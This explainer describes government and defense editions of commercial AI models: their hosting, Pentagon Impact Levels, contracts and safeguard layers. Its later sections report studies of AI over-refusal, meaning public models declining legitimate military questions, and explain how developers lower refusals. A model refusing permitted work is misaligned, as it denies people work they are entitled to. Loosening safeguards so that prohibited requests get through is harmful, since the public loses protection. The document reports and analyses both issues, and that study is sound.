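# Government and defense editions of commercial frontier AI models

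## What is a government edition of a commercial AI model?

A government edition of a commercial AI model is a version of the model, or of a service built on it, that a company offers to public agencies or armed forces under different conditions than its ordinary customers get. The models are large language models, which are programs that take in text and produce text in reply. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok all have government editions.

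The largest buyer is the Pentagon, the US Department of Defense, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025. In December 2025 it opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff commercial AI assistants for unclassified work. Nine months later it counted 1.7 million users among its more than three million personnel. It has also signed agreements to bring commercial models onto its classified networks, which carry secret and top secret information and are separate from the public internet.

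### Hosting, behavior and terms

A government edition can differ from the public product in where it runs, how the model behaves, and what the terms allow. A supplier can change any one of these without changing the others.

ChatGPT Gov differs from commercial ChatGPT mainly in where it is hosted. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Gov* (2025) described a version that agencies set up in their own part of Azure, Microsoft's cloud, using either the commercial Azure or the one Microsoft reserves for government. The model was GPT-4o, OpenAI's flagship at the time, and OpenAI's usual usage policies still applied. By hosting it themselves, agencies could manage their own security and privacy compliance, which OpenAI expected to speed up internal approval for handling sensitive data.

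Claude Gov is a set of models that Anthropic built for US national security customers, and the models themselves differ from the commercial versions. Anthropic reports that they "refuse less when engaging with classified information", meaning that they less often decline all or part of a request. It also claims that they better understand intelligence and defense documents and languages that matter to national security. The hosting differs too, because only agencies working in classified environments can get the models. Anthropic says Claude Gov went through the same safety testing as its other models, but it did not include results in its announcement.

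The terms of use can change even when the model, by the supplier's account, does not. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes a contract under which the Pentagon "may use the AI System for all lawful purposes", followed by clauses on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In the same statement, OpenAI says it is not supplying a model with its guardrails off. It also promises to keep control of the technical safeguards and to run the models only in a cloud, but the clauses it quotes cover only permitted uses, so the public has no contract text for those two promises.

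A product's name is a poor guide to any of this. When the Pentagon added Grok for Government to GenAI.mil, under the supplier name Starshield AI, the department's announcement listed features and a security accreditation but did not describe the model's refusals or the contract.

### Developer, cloud provider, integrator, user

Four parties recur in these arrangements. The developer trains the model. The cloud provider rents out computing in its data centers. An integrator builds the model into a larger system. For example, Claude was in use on classified networks as part of Maven, a military toolkit from the data company Palantir, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The military user, which Pentagon documents call the "mission owner", is the unit or office with the work to do. One company can fill two roles, as Google does when it runs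 its own model in its own cloud.

The Pentagon has rules for how these parties share responsibility, at least for cybersecurity. The Department of Defense's *Cloud Security Playbook* (2025) explains that the cloud provider secures the buildings and the underlying infrastructure, while the mission owner secures its data and configures the services it uses. The mission owner's share shrinks as the provider supplies more of the finished product. The playbook warns that problems start when a mission owner assumes the provider is handling one of the mission owner's own responsibilities.

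A single service can also involve several suppliers. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which sets security requirements for military clouds, gives the example of one company's software running on a second company's cloud in a third company's data center. DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) applies to all three and makes whichever company holds the Pentagon contract responsible for the others' compliance. An integrator can therefore buy from the developer and sell to the Pentagon, and the developer may have no direct contract with the military for that use.

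### The safeguards a request meets

Safeguards are everything that suppliers put in place to prevent misuse of a model, from contract wording to software. Suppose that an analyst at a military headquarters pastes in a secret report on shipping at a foreign port and asks for a one-page summary. The request is harmless, and a system with a full set of safeguards would handle it roughly as follows. (Real systems may lack some of the layers.)

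Usage terms are the rules on permitted use, and they are in place before the analyst types anything. The developer sets them in a published policy, or the parties set them in a contract that replaces or amends that policy. Summarizing a report is plainly lawful and would be acceptable under the contract language OpenAI quotes. The terms don't physically stop an analyst from entering a prohibited request. They take effect only when somebody notices a breach and acts on it, and OpenAI says it could terminate the contract in response.

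When the analyst presses enter, the software combines the request with system instructions, which are standing instructions that users normally do not see. Here, the instructions might be to keep the report's classification markings and add nothing that is not in the report. They are usually written by whoever builds the application, which may be the developer for its own chatbot or the integrator for a system like Maven.

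The request then goes through an input classifier. Classifiers are separate programs that inspect requests or answers and flag or block some of them. The port report should pass, but a report on how a militant group makes nerve agent might not, even though the analyst wants the same service, because a classifier relies mostly on content and has little information about purpose.

The model itself then processes the text, and it tends to decline certain kinds of request because the developer trained it to. A public model may refuse to work with a page stamped "secret", plausibly because a member of the public who has such a page may have a leaked document. Intelligence analysts handle such pages routinely, and Anthropic says it reduced these refusals in Claude Gov.

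An output classifier checks the draft summary before the analyst sees it. It can catch a dangerous answer to a request that looked innocent.

The last layer is a review of logs, the stored records of requests and answers, by software or by people. Amazon's cloud arm, AWS, offers many developers' models through a service called Bedrock. In *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS reserves the right to use automated tools to detect breaches of its own terms or the developer's, and to store or review some inputs and outputs in limited circumstances. On a military system, such access needs an agreement. DISA treats whatever Pentagon users put into or create in a cloud service, along with logs of their activity, as the department's property unless the contract provides otherwise.

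Only some of these layers are part of the model itself. Trained refusals are stored in the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so every copy has them. Classifiers and log review need their own machines, access and upkeep wherever a copy is deployed. OpenAI bases much of its case for the Pentagon deal on this difference. It says it will run and update its own classifiers as part of its "safety stack". It also claims that competing laboratories weakened their technical guardrails for national security work and relied mainly on usage policies, but it offers no evidence for this in the statement.

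### Impact Levels and classified networks

The Pentagon grades cloud services by Impact Level (IL), which reflects how sensitive the data are and how much harm would follow if someone stole them, altered them or cut off access to them. Press reports and company announcements use the levels loosely. The official definitions are in DISA's January 2025 guide, which has four levels.

| Level | Data | Usual connection | Provider staff with access |
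|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Public information and some unclassified information of low sensitivity | Public internet | No citizenship limit |
| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information: sensitive material that law or policy requires agencies to protect | Private link to the Pentagon's unclassified network | US citizens, nationals and other "US persons" |
| IL5 | Controlled information that needs more protection, and unclassified national security systems | Private link to the Pentagon's unclassified network | US citizens, nationals and other "US persons" |
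| IL6 | Classified information up to secret | Private link to SIPRNet, the Pentagon's secret network | US citizens only |

The guide has no IL7. DISA states that missions classified above secret fall outside the guide and follow other policies, and it refers readers to the intelligence community for clouds approved at those levels. The Department of Defense playbook, published a month later, also stops at IL6. An older DISA guide had a section on services above secret, but DISA removed it "to alleviate confusion and any potential inaccuracy", according to the *CC SRG v1r2 Revision History*.

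The label has nevertheless reappeared. In *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies*, the release on its May 2026 deals with eight firms, the Pentagon promised to put their products on "Impact Level 6 (IL6) and Impact Level 7 (IL7)" networks but defined neither level. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Pentagon reaches agreements with 7 leading AI companies* (2026), repeated both terms without explanation. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) gave the same maximum classification level for IL6 as DISA does. Breaking Defense was the most careful about IL7, calling it "a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems". The safest reading is that IL6 means secret and that IL7 is shorthand for something above it, probably top secret, with no public standard defining it.

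US rules classify information as "secret" if its disclosure could seriously damage national security, and as "top secret" if the damage could be exceptionally grave. Each level has its own networks, so approval to operate on one level's networks does not carry over to the other's.

DISA's authorization also covers only one specific service, not the company behind it, and an official on the user's side must then accept the risk of putting particular data there. The levels concern data protection, so Grok for Government's IL5 accreditation indicates which documents staff may paste into it, but not which tasks it will perform with them.

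### Four ways of running a model

The simplest arrangement is the developer's public service. The developer runs the software on machines it owns or rents and has access to every layer of safeguards. Government staff also use these commercial services. OpenAI counted more than 90,000 users at over 3,500 US federal, state and local agencies between 2024 and January 2025. One of those agencies, the Air Force Research Laboratory, used the business version of ChatGPT for administrative work and basic coding.

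In a government cloud, a cloud provider owns the machines and reserves them for public-sector customers. At IL5, DISA requires physical separation from tenants outside the federal government. The provider may add its own conditions. According to Google Cloud's *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional Authorization*, customers who want the company's IL5 service must also use its Assured Workloads controls and a paid support plan.

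The operator of the model in such a cloud varies. With ChatGPT Gov, the agency runs the application on a Microsoft service that supplies the model. With Bedrock, according to AWS's *Data protection*, AWS copies the developer's software into accounts that Amazon's own team owns and operates, and the developer has no access to those accounts, the logs or customers' prompts. However, AWS's *Data retention* says that customers can now use certain models only in a mode that lets AWS share their data with the developer. Both documents describe Bedrock in general, and a military contract could set different terms.

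A classified cloud keeps this division of ownership but isolates the system. DISA requires an IL6 service to run on dedicated equipment in an approved facility, as a closed environment that includes its own management tools. The provider's staff need at least a secret clearance, and five or more must have passed a deeper background investigation. DISA still expects the equipment to be an exact or close copy of the provider's commercial cloud. Microsoft's version, Azure Government Secret, has a direct connection to SIPRNet, and cleared US citizens operate it, according to Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*. A provider can also install machines on a military base and still own them. DISA's guide mentions a shipping container of commercial equipment parked beside a military data center.

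The cloud provider normally owns and runs the classified cloud. The model inside it may be run by the provider, an integrator, or the developer's own cleared personnel, who have government permission to handle classified information. OpenAI says it will operate its safety stack itself in the Pentagon's classified environments and send cleared engineers to help the government use the models.

Edge deployment means running a model on local equipment, such as a vehicle, a drone or a server in the field, instead of in a data center. The military user typically owns the machine, and its personnel or a contractor operate the software. DISA groups "tactical edge" systems with other government-owned services on military premises. The part of the armed forces that owns such a system can authorize it without the approval that a commercial cloud needs. A local copy of the model can work without a connection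 to its developer.

OpenAI says its Pentagon agreement excludes edge devices, and argues that this rules out fully autonomous weapons because they would have to carry the model on board. The argument is sound for a drone that must keep flying after losing its radio link. It is weaker for a weapon that stays connected and receives its targets from software in a data center. In that case, the protection has to come from the classifiers and the contract.

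## Which editions exist, and where do they run?

Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google each have more than one government edition, and the companies often announce an edition months before anyone can use it. The Pentagon said in December 2025 that Grok would join GenAI.mil, but Pentagon staff could not use it there until August 31, 2026. Editions for classified networks are harder to date, because the companies and the Pentagon tend to announce when they sign a deal rather than when use begins. US companies sell all the editions below to US agencies.

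### Anthropic

In November 2024, Anthropic announced a partnership with Palantir and AWS to bring Claude to US intelligence and defense agencies. By July 2025, according to Anthropic, Palantir had built Claude into work on classified networks, where agencies used it to process large amounts of data. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* reported that government customers could already get Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku through AWS. Anthropic's public models have the same names, so these customers seem to have been getting the ordinary models from a different host.

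Anthropic changed the models themselves for Claude Gov, which it announced in June 2025. It says it built them using feedback from government customers and that agencies were already using them by then, but it did not say when that use began. A person familiar with the product told Nextgov/FCW that the models could run in top secret environments. AWS supplies the infrastructure. Anthropic claims that Claude Gov refuses less often, is more proficient in languages, and is better at interpreting cybersecurity data for intelligence analysts.

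Anthropic has also sold agencies accredited versions of Claude for Enterprise, its ordinary business product. In July 2025 it said that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, whose work includes nuclear deterrence, would give more than 10,000 staff access to Claude.

As late as February 2026, Claude was the only model on the systems the military uses for its most sensitive intelligence work, weapons development and operations, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems*. US forces used it through Palantir in the raid on Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Officials had also planned to put Claude on GenAI.mil, but a dispute over contract limits ended that plan, according to Vincent (2026) in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. In October 2026, the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according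 to *Pentagon encerra uso de ferramentas de IA da Anthropic*, Ubirata Online's Portuguese summary of a BBC story.

### OpenAI

ChatGPT Gov became available when OpenAI announced it on January 28, 2025, but each agency had to set it up and approve it before use. OpenAI said agencies could manage security standards such as IL5 this way, and that it was considering extending ChatGPT Gov to Azure's classified regions.

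"OpenAI for Government", launched in June 2025, is a sales program, not a model. OpenAI (2025) put its existing government work, including ChatGPT Gov, under that name and also offered "custom models for national security" on a limited basis. It did not name these models or their customers, or explain what was custom about the models.

The closest match in the public record to the custom models of June 2025 is "OpenAI Mission Models", a term in contract papers that the news site The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. Its article *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that OpenAI's deliverables included testing, evaluating and refining these models for national security problems. One version of the contract, which OpenAI and the Pentagon both call a draft, defined them as having "minimal refusal rates". The term is also a heading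 in the amendment that OpenAI signed on February 27, 2026, but the government redacted everything under it. Mission Models and the custom models may well be the same, though neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon has confirmed it.

ChatGPT Mil began as an agreement on February 9, 2026. In *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), OpenAI promised a custom version of ChatGPT for unclassified work in an authorized government cloud, with safeguards "supporting all lawful uses". It also promised to isolate the department's data and not to use them to train its "public or commercial models". That wording does not cover a model trained only for the government. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) described the promise more broadly in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, writing that the service would not use the data to train its models at all.

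In June, Kelley and Konkel (2026), in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’*, reported a launch date that OpenAI missed by almost two months. ChatGPT Mil opened on August 31, accredited for IL5. The Department of War described it as a "familiar commercial experience" built around chat, files, projects and custom GPTs, which are assistants that users configure for a particular job. More features were to follow. It is expected to be used for planning, policy, logistics and administration, and a person familiar with OpenAI's work gave Vincent the example of filling out travel forms. The launch announcement called the product "tailored to warfighter needs" but did not identify any change to the model.

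OpenAI reached the agreement for its classified-network edition on February 27, 2026, and published a defense of the deal the next day. It did not give a date for the edition's first use.

### xAI

xAI announced Grok for Government on July 14, 2025. According to Dawn, it was a suite of products for federal, state, local and national security customers that included Grok 4, then the company's newest model. xAI said that any federal department or office could now buy them, as Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025) reported. This was a general sales offer. It did not put Grok on GenAI.mil, which did not yet exist.

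The GenAI.mil agreement came on December 22, 2025. The Department of War's *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI* set a target of early 2026 and promised access at IL5, along with "real‑time global insights" from X, Elon Musk's social network. On the same day, xAI's *Supporting the DOW's mission with AI* (2025) announced a second product, a family of "government-optimized" models for classified work, but did not explain what the optimization involved. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promoted the GenAI.mil plan again in January at a SpaceX event.

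In February 2026 a defense official confirmed to Axios that xAI had signed an agreement to put Grok on classified systems and had accepted the Pentagon's "all lawful use" standard. The same article described Grok, Gemini and ChatGPT as all available on unclassified military systems, which conflicts with the Pentagon's launch dates for GenAI.mil. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* also noted that nobody had yet confirmed Grok's arrival there. Axios may have been counting signed agreements as launches, or referring to other platforms. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office had been offering many of the latest generative AI models to some headquarters through the Army's Enterprise Large Language Model Workspace, which uses technology from Ask Sage (CDAO, 2025). August 31 is the better date for GenAI.mil.

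After SpaceX merged with xAI early in 2026, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), the Pentagon launched the product as "Starshield AI's Grok for Government". SpaceX had used the name Starshield for its government satellite business, so the supplier's new name looks like a rebranding under its new owner. The Department of War's launch announcement listed three reasoning modes (auto, fast and expert), customizable workspaces, persistent projects and reusable "playbooks" meant to preserve and spread institutional knowledge. It did not mention the feed from X that the Pentagon had promised in December.

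### Google

Google's edition was the first on GenAI.mil, and it was announced and launched on the same day, December 9, 2025. Staff learned of it from a pop-up that read "I want YOU to use AI" and included a link. At least one senior Army official's office wondered whether hackers were behind the pop-up, according to DefenseScoop reporting that Quiroz-Gutierrez cites. Hegseth resolved the question with a memo telling every member of the department to log in and start using the tool immediately.

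Lopez, in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, an article from the Pentagon's news service, calls the product the department's "special version of Gemini" and gives its clearance as IL5. One feature bases answers on text retrieved from Google Search to make the model less likely to invent facts. According to BGR, some service members told reporters that they saw this as a weakness because the cached search results could be unreliable. Early users mostly praised the tool for memos, slides and award paperwork, but one official called the platform "a collection of stovepiped commercial products that you lock yourself into".

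Google's agreement covering classified work became public in late April 2026, when an unnamed source told Reuters about it, according to The Straits Times. The Pentagon included Google in its own list on May 1. Neither account describes how the classified edition of Gemini differs from the one on GenAI.mil.

### The editions compared

"Not stated" in this table means that the announcements and reports above do not give the detail.

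| Edition | Announced | In service | Network level | Host | Stated difference from the public product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude through Palantir and AWS | November 2024 | By July 2025 | Classified | AWS, with Palantir as integrator | Hosting |
| Claude Gov | June 2025 | Before the announcement | Classified, reportedly up to top secret | AWS | Fewer refusals with classified material; better with defense documents, languages and cybersecurity data |
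| ChatGPT Gov | January 28, 2025 | From the announcement, once an agency set it up | Unclassified, with IL5 as one possible standard | The agency's own Azure cloud | Hosting; same usage policies |
| OpenAI custom models for national security | June 16, 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | "Custom", with no details |
| ChatGPT Mil | February 9, 2026 | August 31, 2026 | IL5 | Authorized government cloud | Custom version; isolated data; support for "all lawful uses" |
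| OpenAI models on classified networks | February 28, 2026 | Not stated | Classified | Cloud only | Contract terms; OpenAI says guardrails stay on |
| Grok for Government, general offer | July 14, 2025 | On sale from the announcement | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Grok for Government on GenAI.mil | December 22, 2025 | August 31, 2026 | IL5 | Not stated | Designed for military and national security users, according to xAI |
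| Grok on classified networks | December 2025 (plan), February 2026 (agreement) | Not stated | Classified | Not stated | "Government-optimized", with no details |
| Gemini for Government on GenAI.mil | December 9, 2025 | December 9, 2025 | IL5 | Google Cloud | "Special version", with no details |
| Gemini on classified networks | April 2026 (leak), May 1, 2026 (official) | Not stated | Classified | Not stated | Not stated |

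Claude Gov is the only entry whose developer has listed changes in the model's behavior. For most of the others, buyers and the public have only a word such as "custom" or "optimized", which could mean a retrained model, different system instructions or just new branding.

### The July 2025 prototype agreements

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. OpenAI had announced its award in June. The stated purpose was to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps instead of answering a single question.

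The legal form is an "other transaction agreement", a kind of contract the Pentagon often uses for prototypes. Such agreements fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the usual rules for government purchasing. Poulson points out that this exempts them from disclosure on USASpending.gov, the government's public spending database. That helps explain why so little was known about their contents for a year.

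The $200 million figure is a maximum. At signing, the Pentagon committed $1,999,998 to Google, about one percent of the ceiling, according to a copy of its notice in EnvZone's *Google Public Sector Lands $200M DOD Contract to Develop Frontier AI* (2025). The contract-tracking site HigherGov lists the same amount for Anthropic. For OpenAI, it lists one dollar more and an end date that the Pentagon has pushed back from June 2026 to June 2027. The parties later widened the work, so the total paid may be much higher than these records show. The $800 million that reports say the Pentagon "handed out" to the four companies in July 2025 is the combined limit, not the amount paid.

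OpenAI and the Pentagon described the same agreement differently. OpenAI gave examples from administration: health care for service members and their families, data on programs and purchasing, and cyber defense. It also said every use had to follow its usage policies. The Pentagon's notice, which Dawn quotes, referred to national security challenges "in both warfighting and enterprise domains".

The released documents are closer to the Pentagon's description. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 heavily redacted pages from the four agreements and their amendments. The companies were to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The applications ranged from logistics and intelligence to warfighting.

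The Pentagon bought access to each company's best language models, and the agreements also set up an exchange of information. The companies could receive test datasets based on military tasks, briefings on operational missions and threats, and the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI. In return, they had to brief the Pentagon on how their models performed and provide case studies, projections of where the technology was heading, and comments on the Pentagon's AI strategy. Google was also supposed to brief officials on how US adversaries use AI and to lead seminars on "responsible AI". Some of these sessions would be classified.

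Engineers and policy staff from all four companies were to join tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis or operation. The companies would also forecast the risks of their own upcoming models, so that the Pentagon could avoid "strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest and that independent assessors should do the job. The forecasts have some value because a developer knows things about its next model that outsiders can't, but they are a poor substitute for independent testing.

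The part of all four agreements most relevant to government editions is the expected "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for problems in areas such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. Anthropic's announcement described prototypes "fine-tuned on DOD data", meaning models trained further on the department's material. Such a prototype could behave differently from both public Claude and Claude Gov. Anthropic did not say whether any would become a regular product.

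How military this work became is open to interpretation. Sophia Goodfriend, a research fellow at the University of Cambridge, told The Intercept that company engineers were working with the department on systems "for surveillance, targeting, and killing". The passages the site quotes are less specific. "Autonomous systems" could mean an armed drone or a driverless supply truck, and the redactions make it impossible to tell which. The Intercept discloses in its articles that it is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the lawsuit has no obvious bearing on documents the government released.

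Later amendments added deliverables to the agreements, but the government redacted the descriptions of these deliverables, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. OpenAI's February 27 amendment is the only classified-network contract among the released papers. It allows the company's engineers to work alongside military staff in "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands, which direct US operations in a region or a field such as cyber. The Intercept is still waiting for the other companies' equivalent papers, so it is unclear whether they agreed to the same arrangement.

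### The May 2026 agreements for classified networks

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced that seven companies would deploy AI on its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and AWS. It added Oracle a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense (2026), and Oracle (2026) published its own statement the same day. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists all eight companies and gives the purpose as "lawful operational use" at IL6 and IL7. SpaceX is included because it has owned xAI's models since the merger.

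AWS, Microsoft and Oracle, three of the eight companies, run clouds and may be supplying infrastructure, other developers' models or both. Nvidia is best known for its chips but also publishes language models and tools for building them. SiliconANGLE said it was unclear which products the contracts covered, and Federal News Network said it was also unclear how the military would use them. OpenAI, xAI and Google already had classified deals, and the Pentagon did not explain whether the May agreements replaced them, extended them or were the same deals announced jointly.

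The announcement is also weak evidence that anything was running in May, because the Pentagon wrote that the companies "will provide resources to deploy" their products at both levels. In July, *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) reported that GenAI.mil already hosted products from OpenAI, SpaceX and others at IL6 and IL7. But the same article quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, as still "looking at" higher classification levels for the platform, and the Pentagon's August announcements gave IL5 for both new products. Edwards probably conflated GenAI.mil, which is for unclassified work, with the May agreements, which are for classified networks.

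*Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*, an October 2026 recap by Executive Gov, lists the eight companies' agreements first, then separately lists ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government as additions to GenAI.mil.

### How many people use GenAI.mil?

Stanley and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, estimated that about 80,000 people in the department were using AI before the platform opened. By February 9, 2026, when the platform was two months old and offered only Gemini, it had more than one million unique users, according to the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. Five of the six military services had made it their main AI platform by then, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*. BGR identified the Coast Guard as the exception.

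The official user total reached 1.3 million at the start of May, and CDAO put it at 1.6 million in June. Stanley gave 1.7 million at the end of June, and the Pentagon was still using that number on August 31. These totals count everyone who has ever used the platform, including people who tried it once after being instructed to by memo, so they don't measure how many people rely on it.

On June 12, Michael said that 1.5 million of the department's 3.5 million people were "using AI every day", according to DefenseScoop (2026). That number falls between the cumulative totals for May and late June, so he was almost certainly counting everyone who had ever used GenAI.mil as a daily user.

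The September figures are harder to reconcile. On September 23, Stanley said that up to two million people a week were using the platform, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*, while Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reports that he claimed more than two million in a single week. Three weeks earlier, only 1.7 million people had ever used it. The arrival of ChatGPT and Grok must have attracted new users, and the more familiar products may have brought back people who had given up on Gemini. Even so, a week with two million users requires at least 300,000 new ones, and if there were only that many, every earlier user would also have had to log in that week. The claim isn't impossible, but no one should rely on it until the Pentagon publishes how it counts users.

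Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, reported on an update that Pentagon officials gave at a conference on September 22. The half a million may be a more useful figure than the larger one from the same week. If "power users" means heavy users, about one in six of the department's roughly three million personnel use the platform heavily.

The number of AI agents that staff have built on the platform is also uncertain. The Pentagon wrote that there were "hundreds of thousands" in May and again in June, but Stanley told an audience at the end of June that there were more than 100,000 custom agents. He may have been using a narrower definition. Neither figure measures how many of those agents are still in use.

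## How is a model made to refuse less, and what is known to have been changed?

Early GenAI.mil users liked the tool for memos, slides and award paperwork, which seldom trigger safeguards. Other military requests are more likely to, such as an instructor's request for a lesson on how insurgents build roadside bombs, or a planner's question about how far people must stand from an exploding shell. A model trained for the general public may decline both because it can't distinguish a soldier from anyone else asking the same question. Researchers call it over-refusal when a model declines a request it should answer.

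The military objects to AI companies' usage rules as well as to over-refusal, so a model that never refused would not fully resolve its complaint. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks*, which relayed a Reuters report from February 2026, officials were frustrated by the companies' restrictions and thought that compliance with US law should be enough.

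In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) argue that a model must answer service members' legitimate questions because military action is inherently violent and service members often need to understand terrorist tactics to defend against them. They work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes its own military language models, so they have a commercial interest in showing that general-purpose models do badly. Anthropic doesn't have that interest, but it seems to have heard a similar complaint. It says it drew on customers' feedback for Claude Gov, and it lists better handling of classified material first among the improvements.

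### How often do public models refuse military questions?

The EdgeRunner team ran the largest published test of how often models refuse military questions. US Army veterans, chiefly one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote 221 questions without help from AI. The team wanted fairly common questions that service members would really ask and that current models would probably refuse. It then asked them of 31 general-purpose models and three of its own.

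Software searched each reply for phrases such as "I can't", and a second language model sorted the flagged replies. A reply counted as a refusal if the model cited safety or policy, and as a deflection if it stayed vague or changed the subject. The team counted blank replies separately. These are its results for some of the models whose developers sell government editions:

| Public model | Answered | Refused | Deflected | Blank |
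|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% | 33.5% | 6.5% | 12.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2% | 45.1% | 12.8% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4% | 54.6% | 3.0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.0% | 60.3% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| Grok 4 | 42.1% | 45.1% | 12.8% | 0% |
| GPT 4.1 | 12.5% | 87.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT 5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% | 0.6% | 0% |

(The rows don't all add up to 100% because a few replies fell into another category, in which the model lacked the information to answer.)

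Across the 31 public models, refusal rates ranged from 25.8% for DeepSeek R1 to 98.2% for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. OpenAI's models refused nearly everything. Grok, which has a reputation for permissiveness, refused at the same rate as Claude 4.5 Opus.

These rates don't apply to everyday military work, because the veterans chose questions they expected models to refuse. When the team had other language models write 1,500 variations on the same questions, GPT 5.2's refusals fell from 95.2% to 80.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 60.3% to 29.2%. The ranking of the models hardly changed, so the test is better for comparing models than for estimating how often a user would meet a refusal. The team has not published the veterans' questions, so outsiders can't check whether all of them deserved an answer. The scoring could also favor the models, since it would count a useless reply as an answer if the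 reply had none of the telltale phrases.

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a test from Virginia Tech, gave almost the opposite result. It has 519 multiple-choice questions based on the law of war, the rules of engagement and the Pentagon's ethics regulation. Claude, GPT and Gemini models drafted the questions, and people checked them. One question describes a strike that would probably kill 15 civilians and asks what the main legal constraint is. The answer is that the expected harm must not be excessive compared with the military advantage, and the attackers must take feasible precautions. Most of the 21 models tested answered nearly every question, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 had refusal rates close to zero.

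GPT-5 Mini answered 94.3% of the Virginia Tech questions correctly, so it can have refused only a few of them, yet it refused 94.7% of the veterans' questions. The most likely explanation is the wording. Johns and colleagues removed violent language from their questions by hand so that any refusals would reflect the model's grasp of military rules instead of a reaction to keywords. That suited their purpose, but it means their test misses many of the refusals the military complains about. A multiple-choice legal question is also probably less likely to trigger a refusal than a request to explain how to do something.

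A few refusals remained. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3 8B declined some questions about weapons control status, the orders that govern when a unit may fire. Johns and colleagues suspect that words such as "engage" and "hostile intent" triggered these refusals. Qwen 3 Next 80B, a Chinese model, declined questions on the law of neutrality, perhaps because they touched on borders and sovereignty. However, the researchers counted any reply that didn't match one of the three options as a refusal, so some refusals may just be badly formatted answers.

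Neither team tested Claude Gov, ChatGPT Mil or any other government edition from the large developers, and all the models in the table above date from 2025 or earlier. The tests show that over-refusal exists and that it depends heavily on how a request is worded. Both tests consist entirely of questions that their creators thought a model should answer, so a model that answered everything, including requests that no one should get help with, would get a perfect refusal score.

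### Why a refusal rate is not enough

Suppose a military office sends a model 1,000 requests in a week, and the usage terms prohibit 50 of them. The supplier can choose among three filters, each of which could be a classifier, a set of trained refusals, or both.

| | Strict filter | Loose filter | Better filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited requests blocked, out of 50 | 45 | 20 | 28 |
| Prohibited requests answered | 5 | 30 | 22 |
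| Legitimate requests blocked, out of 950 | 95 | 10 | 2 |
| Overall refusal rate | 14% | 3% | 3% |

The strict filter would annoy people because two-thirds of its refusals block legitimate work, and it refuses one legitimate request in ten. Replacing it with either the loose filter or the better filter would cut the refusal rate from 14% to 3%, so the supplier could truthfully announce the same improvement for both, and the refusal rate alone would not show how they differ. The loose filter answers 25 more prohibited requests than the strict one, while the better filter answers 17 more and blocks fewer legitimate requests than the loose one.

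If 50 of 1,000 requests are prohibited, a perfect filter would block those 50 and nothing else, for a refusal rate of 5%. Any filter with a lower rate must be letting some prohibited requests through. The real share of prohibited requests on a military network could be far below 5%, which would make the lowest rate possible without letting prohibited requests through lower too, but outsiders can't calculate that rate without knowing the share.

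The 50 can also change. If a new contract permits uses that the old policy prohibited, some prohibited requests become legitimate, and the supplier can stop blocking them without breaking any rule. Whether the public has lost a protection then depends on what the contract allows rather than on how well the filter works. To judge a claim of fewer refusals, a reader needs to know which requests the model now answers, how many prohibited ones it still blocks, and whether the definition of "prohibited" has changed.

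### Ways to lower refusals

A developer can train the model further on requests the developer wants it to answer, paired with good answers, and on examples it should still decline. This training changes the weights, so it affects every copy of the retrained model. If done well, it can teach the model to make finer distinctions, such as between telling a medic how a nerve agent affects the body and explaining how to make the agent.

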